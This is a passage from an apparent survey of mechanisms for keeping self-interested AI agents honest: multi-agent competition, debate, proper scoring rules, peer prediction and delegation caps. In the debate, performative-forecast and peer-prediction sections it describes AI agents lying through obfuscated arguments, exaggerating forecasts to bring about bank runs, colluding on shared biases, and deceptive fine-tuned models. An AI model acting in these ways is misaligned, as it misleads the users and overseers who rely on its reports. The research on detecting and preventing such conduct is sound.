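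A rival's agent now joins the example, and it gains whenever the buyer does not buy. If the first agent leaves her posterior at 0.5, the rival's agent can reveal the truth, and she then buys only half the time. If her posterior is between 0 and 0.5, she does not buy, and the first agent gains by revealing the truth. As long as she is uncertain whether the product suits her, one of the two agents gains by revealing more.

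*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) generalises this argument. If each sender can add any information to what the others reveal, adding senders or making their interests more opposed cannot reduce what the receiver learns, and tends to increase it. But competition does not guarantee full disclosure. If both agents want to sell the same product, neither gains by adding information to the rule that sells 60 per cent of the time. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can hide anything by withholding its report while the other reveals everything.

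### Biases that cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competition between AI providers gives a user everything that a perfectly aligned agent would. They do not require any one agent to be close to aligned. They require some weighted average of the agents' payoffs to be close to the user's own. If agent i gets Uᵢ(a, y) when the user chooses action a in state y, and she gets u(a, y), there must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

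|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the agents' payoffs, and ε measures how far the user is from it. Nobody needs to know the weights for the results to hold.

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults several medical agents, each sponsored by a drug company. Each agent wants the patient to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies, and an agent's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Each drug has one manufacturer, so every prescription gives exactly one agent the extra 0.2. The agents' average payoff is therefore the patient's benefit plus about 0.067, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The constant c removes the 0.067, and ε is zero.

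The biases do not cancel completely if the best treatment may be no drug. The average payoff then favours prescribing something by 0.067. With equal weights and the best constant, ε is 0.033.

In the savings example, the condition holds if and only if some agents want the user to invest too much and others want her to invest too little. With biases of 0.08 and −0.04, for instance, weights of one third and two thirds make the average bias zero. If all the agents have a bias of at least 0.08, ε is at least 0.16, which is too large for the theorems below to guarantee the user more than she would get without advice. The condition is sufficient for good advice but not necessary, because a savings agent that can commit reveals the best share even without competition.

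### Three guarantees

In the model of Collina and colleagues, all the agents have the same information, and each commits to a rule for how it will converse. The user knows these rules and may have information of her own. Their first theorem assumes that she talks to all the agents and responds as well as possible, and that a single aligned agent could tell her enough to identify her best action. In every equilibrium, her expected payoff is then within 2ε of what an aligned agent would give her.

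The drug example shows why. Suppose the doctor's payoff were 0.1 lower than with an aligned agent. Any one of the three agents could switch to telling her everything, and she would make the same better decisions whichever agent switched. Her payoff would rise by 0.1, and so would the average of the agents' payoffs, since that average differs from hers only by a constant. At least one agent would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. The margin of 2ε covers cases in which the average only approximates the user's payoff.

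The second theorem allows an aligned agent to give the user only approximate values for her options, but it requires her to report her current estimates honestly in each round and then choose at random, favouring options that look better. It also assumes that her information and the agents' information are substitutes, so each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Her payoff is then close to the best possible if the conversation is long enough. With ten options and small tolerances for error (0.05 each for her random choices and for differences between the agents, and a 1 per cent chance that the conversation fails to converge), the theorem's formula for the required length gives more than 10³⁰ rounds. Real conversations may converge much faster, but the theorem does not show that they do.

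In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the agents, then talks only to the one that serves her best. The theorem doesn't assume anything about how much an aligned agent could teach her. If the chosen agent left her more than 2ε worse off than an aligned agent would, at least one agent would gain by offering the aligned agent's rule and being chosen. The result fits a firm that tests several models before signing a contract with one provider. However, the agents in this game care about what she does even if she doesn't choose them, and they get nothing for being chosen, so their incentives differ from those of a provider that mainly wants her subscription.

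#### Why the condition is not enough

Agents that ignore one another may leave the user uninformed even if the average of their payoffs matches hers. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, which is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction, and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal.

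Without further information the judge convicts, so a prosecutor who ignores the defence says nothing. The defence lawyer, ignoring the prosecutor, reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", she considers guilt and innocence equally likely and acquits. She is right two thirds of the time, the same as without advice. If the prosecutor took the defence lawyer's rule into account, he would gain by exposing the guilty defendants reported as innocent, and in equilibrium the judge always learns the truth.

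A user who consults several chatbots gets this benefit only if their providers respond to one another. If each provider trains its agent as though users consult no other agent, consulting several may add little.

### Testing whether the biases cancel

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 ethical scenarios. GPT-4.1 mini played the user, prompted to judge each scenario as an ordinary person would. To create imperfectly aligned agents, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase the prompt in 100 ways and ran each version on GPT-4.1 mini. They looked for the weighted average of the agents' scores that came closest to the user's, fitting the weights on some scenarios and testing them on others. In a second test, the average human ratings in a film database stood in for the user's scores, and the researchers gave the model 100 prompts to rate films as an average viewer would.

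With all 100 agents, the best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single agent on ethics and 75 per cent lower on films. When the weights also had to add up to 1, the reductions were 52 and 71 per cent. A simple average did much worse and, for films, was less accurate than the best single agent. The best combinations gave weight to only about 18 agents on ethics and 26 on films. Results were similar when the prompts used more varied personas, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

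Another experiment used Pew Research Center opinion polls, with real respondents as users and nine language models as agents. The best non-negative combination of models consistently matched a respondent better than the best single model did. Error generally fell as the number of models grew.

These tests support the idea that a combination of agents can be closer to a user than any one of them. They are weaker evidence for the theorems, which require the average to be close to the user's payoff for every action and state. The average error can be low even when the error on one important decision is large. The agents in the first two tests were also versions of a single model, and scoring a scenario is very different from pursuing a goal in conversation.

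In a final test, the researchers calculated equilibria for markets of up to six agents, including a market based on film ratings. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical guarantee and was usually higher. In most cases it rose significantly when a second agent joined the first. The simulations did not include language models, so they don't show whether real providers would reach an equilibrium.

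### Agents that treat each user differently

A provider usually serves many people with different goals. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), each user picks one provider after seeing what it offers her. In some markets, agents are personalised and can follow a different rule for each user. In others, every user gets the same anonymous agent, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download.

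The paper assumes that each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that for each user some combination of the providers' parts matches her own payoff. If the agents are personalised, every user does about as well as she would with an aligned agent that knows only what all the providers know. The same condition allows an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful when the agents are anonymous, because a provider may withhold information from everyone if it dislikes what some users would do with it.

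A stronger condition can protect users of anonymous agents. It requires a group of providers in which each provider's payoff is a combination of users' payoffs. The theorems also make further assumptions, for example that these providers can reveal everything they know. When the researchers tested both conditions on opinion polls, with demographic groups as users, the errors were about 40 per cent larger for the stronger one. They also found that a new user with unusual preferences can undo the guarantee for everyone else in an anonymous market, but not in a personalised one.

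This favourable view of personalisation assumes that users compare providers and understand the rules applied to them. In the shopping tests described earlier, models that inferred a user's wealth recommended more expensive products to rich users. A user who sees only her own recommendations may not notice this, in which case a rival can't win her over by treating her better.

### Debate before a judge

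The agents discussed so far want to influence what the user does, but in a debate the designer rewards agents for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents argue for opposing answers in a zero-sum game, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

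*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has written a large change to a program. A second agent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation and cites the documentation of a library (a package of ready-made code). The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The user only has to look up which version is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

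#### When nobody can find the flaw

This process fails if a dishonest agent splits an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both agents can quickly test whether the number is prime and find that it is not, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. The honest agent knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so it loses the debate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose unintentionally in earlier experiments.

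In prover-estimator debate, an honest agent can counter a flawed argument without finding the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and its reward depends on how far off the estimate is. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little.

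Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρδ chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. When a majority of the relevant studies decides a claim and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. When a claim needs all 100 of its parts to be true, ρ is 100. An honest prover may lose if its only available argument is this fragile.

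An honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting, even when the prover's argument is unstable. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 8^q, where q is the number of parts in each claim. This term is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by its definition of stability.

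The guarantee for a trained prover also allows very few exceptions. With ρ = 4 and five levels of smaller claims, it ensures correct answers to 95 per cent of questions only if the prover's knowledge and the stability of its arguments each fail on at most about one question in 400,000.

#### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules for the same kinds of question. One agent splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The other agent either wins by showing that the argument is too fragile or picks one part to debate further. At the end, the judge decides one small question.

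Suppose an agent claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion and that a majority is enough. If fewer than half actually support it, the agent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the agent claims only 50 supporting studies, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile.

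With three levels of 99 claims each and ρ = 4, the opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false claim on each attempt. About 190 attempts raise this chance to 95 per cent, whereas the full argument contains almost a million claims at the lowest level. Each agent does best by being honest whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better without more information about how the judge makes decisions. All these results depend on the judge answering the smallest questions correctly, so they do not cover a judge whom a skilful agent can mislead about simple facts.

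#### Choosing and framing evidence

A debate can also help when agents cannot lie but can choose which evidence to show. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a politician who asks one economist for four historical examples in favour of a higher minimum wage and another for four against it. Both can find four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has more evidence. But if the politician favours examples with an irrelevant feature, such as coming from a country with seven letters in its name, a side with 32 examples to choose from is more likely to have some that qualify than a side with eight.

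A more general rule uses a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples, announced in advance. The side with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the stronger side holds the highest-ranked set 99.8 per cent of the time. The rule favours the side with more examples, even if that side is wrong. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so making that decision may be impractical in large cases.

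A debate can reach the correct verdict and still be harmful. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that agents can influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them.

Small changes in the rules can also reverse the agents' incentives. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models agents that mainly want the user to pick their answer but slightly prefer her to be wrong. When there are two possible answers and the true one is slightly easier to argue for, the agents all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd. This result depends on narrow assumptions, including that the agents answer in turn and reason perfectly about those who answer after them, so it doesn't establish that four agents are safer than three in practice. It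 does show that adding agents doesn't always make a debate more honest.

### People judging a debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease, drawn from a pool of 121, were true. They gave a first answer, talked to one or two AI advisers for three rounds and then answered again. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

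| Participants | Debate, before | Debate, after | Single adviser, before | Single adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Participants were right more often after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, by about 10 percentage points. The difference was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the result for sceptics was not statistically significant.

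Debate helped mainly by preventing people from abandoning correct answers. Participants with mainstream views went from a correct first answer to a wrong final one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Participants were also less overconfident after debates. In a separate test, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the debates correctly 78.5 per cent of the time.

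The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is right. In this experiment, participants reached the correct answer in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for it and 37 per cent when it argued against it. If those rates held, a single adviser would need to be right about 70 per cent of the time to do as well as a debate. A user with a reasonably accurate agent may therefore do worse with a debate, since one side will always argue for the wrong answer. Debate is more useful when she has little idea whether the agent is right. The debaters in this study were only following a prompt, so the results do not show how agents trained to win would affect a human judge.

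### Shared errors and shared interests

Several agents can make the same mistake because they learned from the same data. Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, an answer on which they agree is right 94 per cent of the time. If they rely on the same source for half of all questions, this falls to 86 per cent. If they always rely on the same source, the second answer adds no information and the figure is 80 per cent.

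The same problem limits numerical estimates. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten agents' answers is less accurate than averaging two independent ones, and adding more agents can't reduce the variance below half that of a single agent. Rewarding agents for agreeing would also reward shared errors.

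Collina and colleagues show that a large enough market will probably meet their condition if every provider tries to match the user's interests and the providers' errors are independent and average out to zero. For ten actions, ten states and an ε of 0.1, their formula requires 415 agents to make this 95 per cent likely. Few users have access to that many agents, and agents trained on much the same text do not make independent errors.

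Agents' interests can also overlap. All commercial agents may gain from longer conversations or from a purchase of some kind, and asking several agents does not cancel out a bias they all share. In the medical example, the companies disagree about which drug to prescribe, but they would all rather sell a drug than see the patient recover without one. A company without its own agent is also at a disadvantage, because no agent argues for its product.

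Agents with a common interest also gain from collusion. Two savings agents that both want 0.08 more than the best share can each report 0.08 too much, and if the user believes them, both get the investment they want. Agents with opposite biases have less to gain. If they took turns getting the investment they wanted, each would lose 0.0128 on average, twice as much as if the user always invested the best share. But even rivals may agree on what to leave out. For example, two sellers' agents both benefit if neither mentions a cheaper third product.

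When choosing which agents to ask, the user should consider who pays each one and what data it relies on. If she is considering an expensive insurance policy, an agent that earns nothing from the sale, or one from a company that would rather sell her something cheaper, is more useful than a third agent working on the same commission. She should also get each agent's answer before it has seen the others', then show them all the answers and ask for objections.

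## Rewarding accurate reports

Some of an agent's claims eventually prove true or false, such as a claim that a fund will meet the user's savings goal or that a piece of code will pass its tests. The user or the provider can then reward the agent according to how accurate its report was. A well-designed reward can give the agent a reason to be honest, whereas a track record only helps the user judge how far to trust it.

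### A score that makes honesty the best policy

Suppose an agent believes that a fund will meet the user's goal with probability p, and reports a probability of r. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the fund meets the goal and 1 − r² if it does not. On average the agent expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and lowers the expected score otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting its true belief. If p is 0.7, the agent's expected score is 0.79 for reporting 0.7, 0.75 for reporting 0.9 and 0.70 for reporting 1.

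A payment with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking payments lack it. For example, the agent might receive 1 minus the distance between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 then expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so it claims to be certain.

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is also proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the negative of the loss used to train current language models to predict text. That training rewards a model for predicting what people write, even when it is false.

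Proper scores also assume that the agent maximises its expected score, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes. An agent that only wants to outscore its rivals may do better with an extreme forecast.

### When the agent also gains from its forecast

Now suppose the agent gains k for each unit by which it raises its forecast, and the user multiplies the quadratic score by s. The part of its expected payoff that depends on r is

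kr − s(r − p)²

This is highest at r = p + k/(2s), if that value is between 0 and 1. With k = 1 and s = 10, the agent adds 0.05 to its belief, so it reports 0.65 when it believes 0.60. Raising s to 100 reduces the distortion to 0.005. A user who knows k and s can also subtract the distortion to recover the agent's belief, unless the report is 1. With s = 10, a report of 1 could reflect any belief from 0.95 up.

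The distortion can be much larger if the agent gains from a decision instead of from the forecast itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans a ceremony and books a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall. Suppose the kickback is 1, s is again 10, and the mayor books the hall if the forecast is at least 50 per cent. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20 per cent loses 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 by reporting 50 per cent but gains 1. In general, the forecaster will shift a forecast by up to √(1/10), or about 0.32, to reach the threshold. Keeping the shift below 0.05 would require an s above 400.

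Boutilier subtracts the expert's gain from its payment. The mayor deducts 1 whenever she books the hall, so the expert's total reward, including the kickback, is an ordinary proper score. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal here has this form. If the mayor knows only that the kickback is between 0.8 and 1.2, she can deduct 1, which leaves an incentive to lie of at most 0.2 and shifts the forecast by at most 0.14. The expert lies only near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues. An expert who loses its kickback may refuse to forecast, so Boutilier advises choosing experts who have little interest in the decision or whom the principal can require to take part.

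In the savings example, the user can penalise the agent once she learns the best share, x. Suppose she invests whatever share it reports, and the penalty is s times the squared error in the report. The agent then overstates x by b/(1 + s). With b = 0.08 and s = 3, it overstates x by 0.02, and her loss is 0.0004, compared with 0.0064 without the penalty. In the best cheap-talk equilibrium, her loss would be 0.0263.

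### What a reward means for an AI agent

These calculations assume that the agent wants a high score, as a human forecaster does when it determines their pay. An AI agent's reward might be a training signal, continued use or a payment to its provider, and none of these is necessarily related to the agent's goals.

During training, a high score strengthens the behaviour that produced it. But a model rewarded for accuracy on questions that somebody checks might learn to be accurate only on that kind of question. Multiplying the score by 10 also has little effect if the reward for optimistic answers becomes ten times as strong, because the distortion depends on the ratio of k, the strength of that reward, to s, the scale of the score.

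A promise to keep using an agent if it is accurate is a weaker incentive. The model's weights do not change when one customer stays or leaves, and the model may have no memory of the forecast the customer liked. Mentioning future rewards in the prompt may influence the model, but it works as an instruction, and the model can respond to it even if the reward is not an incentive for it.

The provider receives any accuracy bonus and can retrain the agent. The distortion formula then applies to the provider, with k as its gain from optimistic forecasts and s as its reward for accurate ones. A bonus that is small compared with the provider's commissions will do little to reduce the distortion.

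### When the forecast changes the decision

A user often asks for forecasts to choose between options, and then sees only the result of the option she picks. Suppose fund A has a 50 per cent chance of meeting her goal and fund B a 25 per cent chance. If the agent reports this, she picks A, and the agent's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If it falsely gives A a 20 per cent chance, she picks B, whose failure is easier to predict, so the agent's expected score rises to 0.81 and its forecast for A is never checked against a result.

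*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these probabilities from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who used the logarithmic score. In 2010, they proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can prevent this problem when a user has one forecaster and always picks the option that looks best.

#### Choosing at random

The standard remedy is to give every option some chance of being picked (Chen and colleagues, 2011). The user might pick the better-looking fund 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. She then divides the agent's score by the probability of picking that fund, which multiplies the score by 1.11 for the better-looking fund and by 10 for the other. On average, the agent receives the sum of its scores for both funds, whichever one looks better. It averages 1.56 if it is honest and 1.47 if it tells the lie about A.

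Under this scheme, the user chooses the worse fund a tenth of the time, which lowers her chance of meeting her goal from 50 to 47.5 per cent. She could reduce this loss by choosing it only 1 per cent of the time, but the score would then be multiplied by 100 on those occasions, and the agent's reward would depend heavily on luck. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a very bad option at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

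*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choices by having agents forecast the user's private evidence about each option. The user can score these forecasts whichever option she chooses, but she needs independent evidence and must report it truthfully when she calculates the reward.

#### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to reward each of two forecasters with its own score minus the other's. Steering the user to a more predictable fund then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

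Suppose both forecasters falsely give fund A a 20 per cent chance, so the user picks B and each receives zero. Because she believes the more favourable forecast for each fund, either forecaster can switch to the true 50 per cent, get her to pick A and beat its rival by 0.09 on average. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the user picks the best option and both forecasts for it are honest. No symmetric rule achieves this unless the scores are zero-sum.

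The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training accounted for how forecasts affected the decision. With ordinary scoring, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's payoff stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept rising. The method does not remove incentives from outside the score, so two forecasters that both earn a commission on B could still steer her towards it.

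#### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect, as McCarthy did explicitly in 1956.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if they expect one, so the probability of a run after a forecast of r is

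r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent each produce exactly the probability they state. The 10 per cent forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.91. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6 per cent and the expected score to 0.946, the highest possible. An AI that maximised this score would exaggerate the danger and help to cause the run.

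Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score, meaning one for which reporting the true belief is the only optimal choice, can fail in this way. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no forecasts, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits with a penalty that grows, on average, with the gap between the forecast and the agent's belief.

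Training on past events does not directly reward such steering, because a forecast cannot change the past. Hudson lists other ways it could arise. For example, a model might compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, or it might start to steer only after deployment, when it can influence events.

### When the truth never comes out

The user may never learn whether a summary was fair or a contract was safe. In such cases, peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, can score an agent by how well its answer helps to predict another agent's answer.

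Suppose half of all contracts of a certain kind are risky. Agents A and B read one separately, and each judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. A third model, called the expert, first estimates that B will answer "risky" with probability 0.5. It then reads A's answer, which is "risky", and raises its estimate to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Finally it sees B's answer, and A's score is

log(probability of B's answer after reading A's / probability before)

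If B also answers "risky", A receives log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31. If B answers "safe", A receives log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. If A believes the contract is risky and B is honest, A expects 0.07 from answering "risky" and −0.21 from answering "safe". A should therefore be honest too, and nobody has to find out whether the contract is risky.

#### Equilibria without information

Answering "safe" to every contract is also an equilibrium. If B does this and the expert knows it, nothing A says can improve the prediction. A's score is zero whatever it says, so A may as well answer "safe" every time, and the same is true for B. Both agents earn less this way than by being honest. If the user instead paid $1 for matching answers, the agents would earn $1 by always saying "safe" and only $0.68 on average by being honest.

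Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) prove in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that no equilibrium gives an agent a higher average score than honesty does when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. The average score for honest answers equals their mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. An agent cannot increase the mutual information by ignoring or distorting what it knows.

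But some dishonest equilibria score as well as honest reporting. If A and B both swap "safe" and "risky", their answers predict each other just as accurately. The score also rewards shared errors. Two agents that copy the same article score log 2, or 0.69, even if the article is right only half the time. This is about ten times the score of the two independent readers.

### Peer prediction with language models

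Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. The expert first saw three earlier questions with both agents' answers. It then estimated the probability of the second agent's full answer to a new question, including the reasoning, once with access to the first agent's answer and once without.

In the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This second step used no correct answers, but it restored most of the accuracy the model had lost and worked better than training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters.

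Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Peer prediction became better at telling them apart as the agents grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times as large. Direct judgements were worse than guessing when the deceptive agents were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. The researchers explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so its predictions depend heavily on whether the other agent's answer is honest.

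Model size does not fully explain how often the honest answer scored higher, which ranged from 44 to 81 per cent of questions across combinations of expert and agent. The lowest figure came from an expert with 3 billion parameters and agents with 7 billion. Peer prediction also does not always beat an ordinary judge at recognising correct answers. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with correctness for agents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

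| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because answers are either right or wrong while peer scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer scores. Someone who has a capable, trusted judge should therefore use it directly. Without one, Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a few questions with known answers and keeping the best.

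The correlation between peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged results by field, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that agents' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Their theorem for agents with different beliefs requires many agents and experts. With four possible answers and moderate differences in belief (I₀ = L₀ = 1 in their notation), its formula requires about 1,470 of each for 95 per cent confidence that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying.

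#### Deceivers in the majority

The method was run with four agents and an expert of 7 billion parameters. It penalised deceptive agents when one of the four was deceptive, but rewarded them when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, it still rewarded honesty over deception when two agents were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. A user who consults several copies of one biased model may therefore end up rewarding the bias.

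Most of the deceptive agents were prompted to give false but convincing answers. The researchers found similar trends with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Neither kind of agent was trying to get a high peer score. The training experiment did reward high scores, but it used a fixed set of answers, so the model could not find new ways to exploit the expert.

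### Using peer scores to control what agents do

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores to make agents reveal their preferences and abilities as well as their information. In their example, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both agents are type H if the state is 1, while one is H and the other L if it is 0. The designer wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, 0 or 1, but each agent always prefers action 1.

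An H agent thinks the other agent is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain the other is H. Each agent reports its type, and the designer applies a quadratic score to the belief that goes with that report, using the other agent's report as the outcome. An H agent's expected score is 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it claims to be L, while an L agent's is 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it claims to be H. The designer also deducts whatever the agent gains from action 1, much as Boutilier's mayor deducts the kickback, and imposes an infinite penalty for disobedience. With these rewards, honest reports and obedience form an equilibrium in which the designer always gets the actions she wants.

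The general result covers any outcome the agents can carry out, if different types have different beliefs about the other agents. The designer must multiply the score by at least M/δ, where M is the most an agent could gain from a false report without the score and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. If one type puts the probability that the other agent is H at 0.67 and another puts it at 0.66, δ is 0.0002. With M = 1, the multiplier must be at least 5,000.

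Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited, since raising a reward for an AI agent need not cost money, and they present their result as a benchmark. In practice, the designer would also have to know what each type believes about the others, and small errors could undo the scheme. If the first type's true belief is 0.67, but she records it as 0.68 and the second type's as 0.67, an agent of the first type scores best by claiming to be the second, and multiplying the score by 5,000 strengthens its incentive to lie. Qiu and colleagues do not need this knowledge because their expert estimates how the answers are related, but their method rewards agents only for what they say, not for what they do.

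## Letting the agent act: limits on its choices

Scores and checks give an agent reasons to report honestly, but the user still makes the decision. She can instead let the agent decide and limit its choices. In the savings example, the agent would invest the money itself, perhaps up to a maximum share.

### Handing over the savings decision

An agent with full control invests x + b, so the user loses b². At b = 0.08 this is 0.0064, about a quarter of what she loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

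She can do better by setting a cap, the highest share the agent may invest. With a cap at c, the agent invests x + b as long as this is below c, and otherwise invests c. Her average loss is

b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term comes from the states in which the agent invests the amount it wants, and the other two come from the states in which the cap stops it. As the cap c rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. At that cap, the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

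At b = 0.08 the best cap is 0.92. It limits the agent's investment when x is above 0.84, and in those cases the capped investment is right on average because 0.92 is the midpoint between 0.84 and 1. A minimum share would only hurt the user, because the agent already invests too much.

| Bias b | Loss from talk | Loss from full delegation | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.96 | 0.0015 |
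| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.92 | 0.0057 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.88 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 |

The figures for full delegation assume that the agent can borrow to invest more than her savings. A ban on borrowing is a cap at 1, which lowers the loss to 0.0061 when b = 0.08.

The cap matters little when the bias is small. At b = 0.25, where talk conveys nothing, the cap cuts the loss from delegation by a third. Once b reaches 0.5, the best cap is 0.5 and the agent always invests that amount, so the user would do just as well deciding alone.

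A cap is easy to enforce, because the user only has to observe the amount invested and never needs to learn x. Setting the cap somewhat too low also adds little to her loss. If she sets it at 0.88 for an agent whose bias is only 0.04, she loses 0.0019, compared with 0.0015 under the best cap. If she instead subtracted 0.12 from that agent's reports, she would lose 0.0064.

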